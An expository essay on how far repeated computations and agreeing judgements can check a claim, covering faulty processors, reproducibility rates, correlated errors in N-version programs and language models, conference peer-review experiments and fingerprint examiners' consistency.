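The 1.5% error rate came from volunteers' own computers, but professional data centres have faulty processors too. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes processor cores at Google that sometimes gave wrong answers with no other sign of a fault, whereas programmers tend to assume that a broken chip will crash. It calls these cores "mercurial" and notes that a small change to a program can make their errors much more or less common.

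Google has since published an estimate, in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), that about 1,000 chips in every million can silently miscalculate. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of machine, and the researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their tests miss some faults. Meta has found a similar rate of one in a thousand, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. In one case at Meta, a simple database calculation wrongly returned 0, and the company lost data as a result.

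If one chip in a thousand is faulty, the chance that two unrelated computers running the same calculation both have a faulty chip is about one in a million. But a job that uses 1,000 unscreened chips has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty chip.

These faulty chips fail only occasionally. In Google's tests, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks per chip. Errors can depend on temperature and voltage, so a second run on the same chip may or may not repeat the mistake. Running the computation on a different chip is a better check. For one type of server, Google caught only 12% of the defective machines before putting them into service. Manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of the selected chips that Google sent back.

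Zheng and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance started the same AI training run ten times from the same saved point. The first two runs went wrong, the next two were fine, and four of the later ones went wrong at different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause a failure at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware, and they eventually found a defective GPU.

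Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. The company now has two groups of GPUs carry out the same training step on the same data and compares the results bit by bit. This works only because ByteDance has made its training repeatable. Otherwise, harmless differences from adding numbers in a different order would hide the differences caused by faulty chips. Some of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied gave a wrong result every time they repeated the calculation that had exposed them, but the hardest to catch did so only about once in 100 million attempts. Because a defective chip can be right so often, a single match is poor evidence that the chip is sound, even though it is good evidence that the result is right.

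### How often published results come out the same

Researchers who re-run published analyses usually run into more ordinary problems. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske et al., 2026), one of the largest recent studies, sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for only 24% of them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. The team tested 143 papers and reproduced the results precisely for 54% and at least approximately for 74%.

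Those percentages understate how well re-running works, because many authors had shared their data but not their code. In those cases the team had to write its own program from the description in the paper, and a mismatch might just mean that the description was vague. When authors had shared both, 77% of the results matched precisely and 91% matched at least approximately. In the other 9%, the authors' own code and data gave a substantially different answer from the published one.

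The rate of precise matches also varied by field. Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, reports 72% for economics and 66% for political science, compared with roughly half or less for psychology and education. He attributes the difference partly to research culture, since economists and political scientists share data and code more routinely.

Results from other subjects are spread widely:

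- In management science, researchers fully or largely reproduced 95% of studies, according to the summary in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025). The figure falls to 68% if studies with inaccessible data count as failures.
- In machine learning, *CORE-Bench* (2024) looked at 28 attempts to reproduce papers that had shared code and data, and found that 10 had succeeded only in part.
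- In AI research more broadly, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports at least partial success for six of seven papers with shared code and data, but for only a third of the 15 that had shared just the data.
- In software engineering, *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) examined 100 packages of research code and data. Only 64 would run even partly, and 14 fully reproduced the published results.

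These figures can't be used to rank the fields, because the standards differ. *CORE-Bench* counts a paper as reproduced if its main claims hold and the numbers are close, while other studies test for an exact match. The comparison between papers with and without shared code is also less conclusive than it looks, because it covers only 22 papers and authors who share their code may be more careful anyway.

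The software engineers' low score is surprising because they write programs for a living and had published these packages for others to use. A major obstacle was that the packages did not explain how to tell whether a run had worked. Of the 40 that ran completely, 12 gave different results from the paper and 2 gave none. In a survey for *A Framework for Supporting the Reproducibility of Computational Experiments* (2025), 79% of researchers also named missing information as a main challenge, ahead of unavailable data and unavailable code (63% each) and failed installations (50%). Rediff's *Landmark Study Assesses Reproducibility in Social and Behavioural Science Research* (2026) adds coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record-keeping to the list of causes.

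Most of these failures show poor record-keeping, not false conclusions. A result can also come out the same every time and still be wrong. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large project, led by the economist Abel Brodeur, that re-ran papers in economics and political science and also examined their code. Its members found coding errors in 25% of the papers, not counting minor problems such as a missing software package. Running the code again would have repeated many of those errors, so someone had to read the code to find them.

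## When agreement between two systems is evidence

Re-running a computation repeats its mistakes, so a checker may want to compare the result with one from a system that somebody else built. *Two-system agreement* means that two separately built or separately informed checkers reach the same answer. It is strong evidence if the checkers rarely make the same mistakes, but adds little to what either shows alone if they usually do.

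### What an agreed answer is worth

Suppose two systems answer multiple-choice questions with four options, and each is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so knowing that one system is wrong about a question tells you nothing about whether the other is. A system that errs is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. Then:

- both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
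- both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- both choose the same wrong option with probability 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013

The systems agree when both are right or both choose the same wrong option, so

chance that an agreed answer is right = 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.013) ≈ 0.98

Each system alone is wrong on one question in five, but only about one agreed answer in fifty is wrong.

Now suppose that each system is still right 80% of the time, but that both are wrong on 12% of questions, and that they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each is wrong on 20% of questions in total, so each is wrong by itself on 8%. That leaves 100 − 12 − 8 − 8 = 72% on which both are right. They choose the same wrong option on 0.6 × 12 = 7.2%, so

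chance that an agreed answer is right = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.072) ≈ 0.91

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Only one right | 32% | 16% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 98% | 91% |

When the two systems have errors in common, the share of their agreed answers that are wrong rises from 2% to 9%, although neither system is less accurate. They also agree more often, on 79% of questions instead of 65%, so judging pairs by how often they agree would favor the worse pair. In the extreme case, two copies of the same system always agree, but they are right only 80% of the time, the same as one copy.

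Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because at least one of the systems must be wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that rely on this. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much, leaving the crew to use backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither system detects an error when both programs give the same wrong output.

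### Why separate construction does not give independence

If two teams write programs without talking to each other, neither can copy the other's bugs. Their errors can still coincide, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a model of this. In the model, each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the chance that a separately written program fails on it. Two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

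chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

An estimate that assumes independence uses only the term (average of θ)² and omits the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than the estimate predicts, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the problem gets worse as the variation grows.

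For example, suppose that 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the other 1% cause one half the time:

- One program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.
- The independent estimate for both is 0.005² = 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000.
- The true figure for both is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 1 in 400.

Joint failure is therefore 100 times as common as it would be if the programs failed independently. When one program fails, the input must be one of the difficult 1%, and the other program has an even chance of failing on it too. The second program still helps, since the two fail together only half as often as either one fails, but it helps far less than it would if their failures were independent.

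### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978. Advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed the programs would fail independently. Two early experiments could not have tested that assumption, because the researchers treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it.

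Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with 27 programs, written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, who did not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

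Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Knight and Leveson's figures imply that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching was not an obvious cause, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

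Some students had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 180° if that point lies between the others and 0° if it lies at one end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct on paper, but at limited precision, two slightly different angles may have the same computed cosine.

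About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch many of the slips that only one person makes, leaving the misunderstandings that many people share. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they add that many of the faults that made programs fail together looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which programs fail together because an input is difficult, even if they go wrong in different ways.

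A majority vote still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three programs, about 18 times lower than for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 600 times lower than for one program.

### The criticism of the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. As Knight and Leveson quote them, they objected to a "casual programming process" and said 200 tests were too few for software that lives depend on. They also said the problem was too small to allow much variety, with a specification of 6 pages compared with 64 in a later UCLA experiment. That experiment found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that its programmers removed before accepting their six programs.

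Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which were only an entry requirement for the experiment. They also argued that the longer UCLA specification reduced variety by prescribing which algorithms to use. Most importantly, they argued that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. The UCLA team had not tested this. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities had, and its results also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in the NASA study.

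The reply deals well with the claim that better methods had already produced independent failures. It can't show that the effect would be the same size for professional programmers or much larger programs. Knight and Leveson said in 1986 that their result applied to the problem they studied and might not extend to others, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works.

Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which describes the correlation between faults as still debatable. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different programs improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

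### Wrong answers that language models share

Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, since five programs cost about five times as much as one. Language models have made extra programs cheap, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Asking several models the same question is even cheaper, but comparing their answers is a useful check only if the models do not tend to make the same mistakes.

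Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, which is the figure used in the calculation above. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

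Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models built on the same architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Choosing two highly accurate models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

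Not all of this agreement shows that the models have a common origin. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and the comparison with random choices doesn't account for that. Both leaderboards also use questions from MMLU, whose answer key contains errors. If two models correctly answer a question whose listed answer is wrong, they count as sharing a mistake. But when both models choose a tempting wrong option, their agreement is equally misleading to someone relying on it, whatever the reason for their choice.

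Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method counts a wrong answer as correct whenever the marking model made the same mistake, so it inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marking model. The inflation was greatest for models from the same company or family as the marking model.

More recent evidence suggests that some pairs of models share fewer errors than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, including GPT-5.6. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much less space two models' answers took when compressed together rather than separately. The difference is larger when the answers share more patterns. After correcting for the mix of characters in the answers, they compared this measure with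 shared errors on ten separate benchmarks.

Pairs of systems whose texts had less in common, as measured by compression, tended to share fewer errors. Shared error averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Similarity of meaning alone did not predict shared error, and the corresponding averages were 0.141 and 0.139. The link with compression is modest, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, but the method could help someone choose a second checker.

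### When a model agrees with itself

An easier approach is to ask one model the same question many times and trust an answer it gives consistently. Repetition can reveal an answer that varies by chance, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 students, with 50 answers to each question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. More consistent answers were right more often, but the relationship was weak. On GPQA, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

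Part of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding rearranged the options for 48 questions, gpt-4.1 kept the same majority answer across orders for only 56% of them, so some of its apparent confidence came from favoring a letter regardless of the answer next to it.

These models are old, so the 48% is not an estimate for current systems. The students did not record exactly which versions they used, but Ding's own repeat of part of the study used versions from April 2025. Ding also checked three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, with only ten answers per question. Claude Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of the questions and wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. Some of the GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make all of these error rates too high.

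Asking a different company's model did not fully solve the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%). Ding estimated that about 38% would have matched by chance, given how often each model chose each letter when it was wrong. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Kim and colleagues' much larger one.

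Ding did find self-agreement useful for deciding when to stop asking a model the same question. A program that stopped once the answers had settled needed 60% fewer answers on average and made no more errors. Consistent answers were a reasonable sign that asking again would not change the majority answer, even when that answer was wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published a result now called the *jury theorem*. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability p, and their votes are independent. If p is more than 1/2, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

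Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If 11 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

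The theorem depends on voters making errors independently, and differences in difficulty between questions can undermine that independence, just as differences between inputs do in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward, and each voter gets them right 70% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each voter gets them right only 20% of the time. A single voter is right on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% of questions, as before. But the majority vote of a large group will be right on nearly all the straightforward questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy levels off at 80% however many voters are added, even if none of them has spoken to any of the others.

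A majority vote among language models can be much less accurate than it would be if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models were right about 75% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 84.3% of the time. It beat 11 of the models but did worse than the other four, including the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%.

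Giving weaker models the same vote as stronger ones doesn't alone explain the result, because the group would still have beaten Gemini if the models' errors had been independent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes often failed to pick out the correct answer.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data. A question about tax penalties had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to avoid options such as "none of the above". Adding more models with the same missing information and tendencies would have made the majority larger without making it more accurate.

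### What makes agreement count

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If two systems are each right 80% of the time and err independently, an agreed answer to a yes-or-no question is right 94% of the time. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but with more options they can differ, so the figure rises to 98% with four options and above 99.99% with 1,000. This is why matching results from repeated prime tests are such good evidence against random faults. But the wrong answers must also be spread out. If one misconception is popular, agreement on a question with 1,000 possible answers is closer in strength to agreement on a yes-or-no question. Ding found that wrong answers on AIME, where any whole number from 0 to 999 is possible, were often scattered.

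It also helps if the systems use different methods, because they may then find different inputs difficult. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to cover this. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The *covariance* is positive if the methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. In the earlier example, both programs failed half the time on the same 1% of inputs. If one program instead used a method that failed half the time on a different 1%, the two would never fail together, whereas independent programs sometimes would. Two surveyors who measure a field with the same stretched tape will get the same wrong length, but if one uses the tape and the other a laser, they probably won't.

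Different methods do not help if they start from the same false information. Knight and Leveson let their students use any reference books they liked, so a wrong formula in a popular textbook could have reached several programs. Two newspapers that rely on one news agency can repeat the same error, as can two chroniclers who read the same earlier account.

Copying quickly weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose the second system in the original example copies the first system's answer on a quarter of the questions and works independently on the rest. They are then both right on 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 64 = 68% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 1.33 = 6%. An agreed answer is right 68/74 ≈ 92% of the time, almost as low as in the example with shared errors. A checker should therefore record an answer before seeing anybody else's. If two people have already answered,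 a shared unusual mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, which they could easily have reached separately.

Testing two systems on the same questions, with known answers, shows how often they share errors. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this for each pair of models when one marks the other's work. With 100 questions, the systems in the original example should both be wrong on about 4 if their errors are independent, and on about 12 if they share errors as in the second calculation. Measuring shared errors takes far more questions when failures are rare. Knight and Leveson's programs failed on so few inputs that a thousand tests would probably have produced no joint failures if the failures were independent, and only about one at the actual rate.

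## What happens when a judgement is repeated

Researchers could measure the errors that programs and language models share because they knew the right answers. Nobody has an answer key for which research papers deserve publication, but conference organisers can give the same papers to two committees and see how often the verdicts match.

### Four claims about a job candidate

Suppose a panel is choosing a head teacher, and its members make four claims about a candidate called Amina:

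- "Amina has a lot of experience" is vague. The panel can fix this by choosing a number, such as ten years of teaching, and looking at her record.
- "Amina is better company than Ben" is a matter of taste. A member who prefers Ben's company needn't think that anyone else is mistaken.
- "Amina wrote her application without help" is a factual claim that is hard to check. It is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which.
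- "Amina is a stronger candidate than Ben" is a *judgement-based claim*. The verdict depends on weighing considerations that no agreed rule combines.

The panel could agree on every score and still disagree about which candidate is stronger. Suppose Amina gets 9 out of 10 for experience and 5 for her interview, while Ben gets 6 and 7. If the two scores count equally, Amina wins by 7 to 6.5. If the interview counts double, Ben wins by about 6.7 to 6.3. Unlike people with different tastes, the members will probably give each other reasons for their weights, and some may change their minds. Fixing the weights in advance would make the arithmetic repeatable, but the members would still have to choose them.

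Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, draws a similar distinction for tasks given to AI systems. Each task has a "reliability ceiling":

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If four outputs are equally likely and the prompt narrows them to two, it removes one of two bits of uncertainty, so R* is 1/2. Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into a part that more information could remove and a subjective part that no information could. For example, somebody could supply a missing reference for Amina, but there may be no correct weight to give an interview.

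The formula needs the probability that each output is the right one. For a claim that rests on judgement, this probability has no clear meaning, except perhaps as the share of people who would prefer that output.

### When the standard is in dispute

Some disagreements about how to weigh criteria last for generations. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie called the concepts behind them "essentially contested", and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. People who call a country a democracy are usually praising it for several things, such as fair elections, equal rights and wide participation in government. They rank these differently, know that others disagree with their ranking, and defend it against the alternatives.

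Gallie compared this to an imaginary sport in which a team becomes champion by how well it plays, not how often it wins. Each team has its own style, and its supporters try to persuade everybody else that this is the best way to play. Supporters of different teams could watch every match together and still disagree about which style is best.

One objection is that people who use "democracy" differently may be talking about different things. Gallie answered that they are arguing about one concept if they all appeal to an original example or tradition whose authority they accept. This test is reasonable, although the tradition may be hard to identify. The word "essentially" is harder to defend, because a dispute that has lasted for centuries may still end. Thermometer makers also once lacked an agreed standard, but they later adopted one.

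Another opinion does little to settle such a dispute. If one political scientist ranks countries mainly by turnout and another mainly by the independence of their courts, a third opinion will show which ranking has more support, but not which is correct.

### Two committees and the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly selected about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and had two separate committees judge each one. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%.

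Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second test in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They ran it in 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions. They again duplicated about 10% of the papers and gave the two copies of each to different reviewers, who did not know there was another copy.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
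| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances that the other committee would have rejected | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on most papers because they rejected most of them. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35.1% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual rate was about a third lower. But the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. The 2014 figure is less certain because it is based on so few acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 62%.

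The 23.0% also slightly understates the disagreement. Authors withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers after seeing the reviews, and these were counted as agreements. Without them, the disagreement rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%.

Committees disagreed even more about which papers were outstanding. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or special attention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

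The organisers then showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the responses, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other one. If near misses count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous.

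The committees sometimes disagreed because one had found an incorrect proof, or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed, rather than because they weighed the paper's merits differently. Reviewers can check these things, and better checking would have made the verdicts more consistent, but reviewers would still have had to judge how much originality makes up for a weak experiment.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a reviewer's score reflects opinions that other reviewers don't share. They modelled each score as

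score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's usual generosity + everything else

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the differences in generosity were removed, "everything else" accounted for about half of the remaining variation. Cortes and Lawrence call this part subjective, but it would also include a reviewer's misreading of a proof.

### Many analysts and one dataset

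Statistical analysis involves judgement, although it looks less open to it than peer review. Running the same code again should give the same answer, but analysts who write their own code have to decide which cases to leave out, what to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published what *TOP 2025*, a set of guidelines for open research, calls the first demonstration of a many-analyst study. They gave 61 analysts in 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. *Building an open-source community to enhance autonomic nervous system signal analysis* reports estimated odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.93 means the odds of a red card were nearly three times as high for dark-skinned players.

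Part of the spread may have come from ambiguity in the question. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, sociologists who re-analysed the study found four interpretations of the question. For example, "more likely" could mean more likely overall or more likely among players in the same position. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that three avoidable pitfalls also contributed to the variation in such studies.

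Repeated judgements can differ even when the question has a clear yes-or-no answer. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans from 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* explains that the teams tested nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, and their choices affected their conclusions.

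In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues asked 73 teams whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used the same international survey data, but their estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Breznau and colleagues followed every step of each team's work, expecting to find which decisions mattered most, but the teams' decisions explained very little of the variation in their estimates.

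Engzell (2023) objected in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses instead of one. The data had two measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies such as pensions, healthcare and housing, which already makes twelve combinations. Most of the estimates were close to zero, in line with an earlier study of the same question, and much of the variation was among results from the same team. One team had decided that the data could not reliably test the hypothesis.

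Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had been imitating a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than looking for the best test. Both points seem right. The range overstates how far analysts would disagree about one precise question, but published hypotheses are often this imprecise, and readers usually see only one team's interpretation.

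Another worry is that organisers of these studies choose unusually contentious questions. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead took a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and selected one claim from each. At least five analysts re-examined each claim using the original data. The project involved 457 analysts and 504 re-analyses:

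- 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study.
- 24% found no effect or were inconclusive.
- 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

All the analysts supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If every re-analysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree on only about 22 claims, so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. Re-analyses supported the original conclusion more often for experiments than for observational data, by 13 percentage points.

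The sizes of the effects matched less well than the conclusions. Only 34% of the re-analyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Letting the analysts read the original paper could have increased agreement, as could excluding studies whose results the organisers had tried and failed to reproduce. But Aczel and colleagues point out that some analysts may have wanted to find something new or used weaker methods than the original researchers.

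Researchers can now run similar studies with AI systems. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that AI agents disagreed much as human teams do, although they tried a narrower range of methods. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes varying the AI model and the wording of its instructions to test how each affects the result. Such studies can show inexpensively that a conclusion depends on the analysis. But if the agents all agree, they may still have left out a method that would have changed the answer.

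### The same fingerprints, seven months later

When two people disagree, they may be applying different standards. Asking one person the same question twice shows how much their own verdict varies.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested whether 72 fingerprint examiners would repeat their own decisions. Each examiner compared pairs of prints, one resembling a print from a crime scene and the other a clearer print from a known person. For each pair, the examiner could answer "same finger", "different fingers" or "inconclusive". About seven months later, each examiner received 25 of the same pairs again, without being told that they were repeats.

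Two prints either came from the same finger or did not, and the researchers knew which. But examiners also have to judge whether the prints contain enough detail to support a conclusion, because they have no numerical standard for "enough". Most of the inconsistency was in this judgement.

Examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions that the prints matched, and about 90% of their correct decisions that they didn't. They were much less consistent about the pairs they considered difficult:

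| Decision that the prints matched | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner also made it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy or moderate pairs | 92% | 85% |
| Difficult pairs | 69% | 55% |

Examiners tended to disagree with one another about the same pairs on which they changed their own minds. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from borderline cases rather than from some examiners always being stricter than others. By contrast, a panel member who always gives more weight to interviews would reliably repeat her own verdict but keep disagreeing with her colleagues.

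### Reliable verdicts and valid verdicts

*Reliability* is the extent to which different judges, or the same judge on different occasions, reach the same verdict. *Validity* is the extent to which the verdicts are right.

Cortes and Lawrence give an example of reliability without validity. If two committees accepted papers according to how many references they contained, the committees would always agree but would not be choosing the best papers.

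The fingerprint study shows nearly the opposite, that examiners can disagree often and still make few false matches. In the first test, the 72 examiners made 1,615 decisions that two prints matched, and only three were wrong. Yet for difficult pairs, another examiner reached the same decision only 55% of the time. Two examiners can differ without either being wrong, because "inconclusive" doesn't contradict "same finger" the way "different fingers" would.

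Checking the validity of peer review is harder. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores from 2014 with the papers' citation counts seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. This doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since citations can depend on more than a paper's soundness. Most accepted papers also had high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range.

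Cortes and Lawrence also argue that inconsistency can be useful when reviewers are bound to make some mistakes. If every committee has the same prejudice against a type of paper, such papers will never get in, whereas differing prejudices give authors a chance elsewhere.

### How much a second verdict can show

These results support a general argument about repeating judgements:

1. Repeating a procedure checks a claim only if the inputs and a public rule fix the verdict.
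2. Agreement is evidence for a claim only if the judges make errors independently and there is a correct answer for them to reach.
3. Judgement-based claims often lack a rule, independent judges or a correct answer.
4. Therefore, repeating a judgement or finding that judges agree is often not a check on the claim.

One could reply that trained experts who get feedback do converge, and that many predict well. Weather forecasters are the standard example, because they forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had enough practice and feedback.

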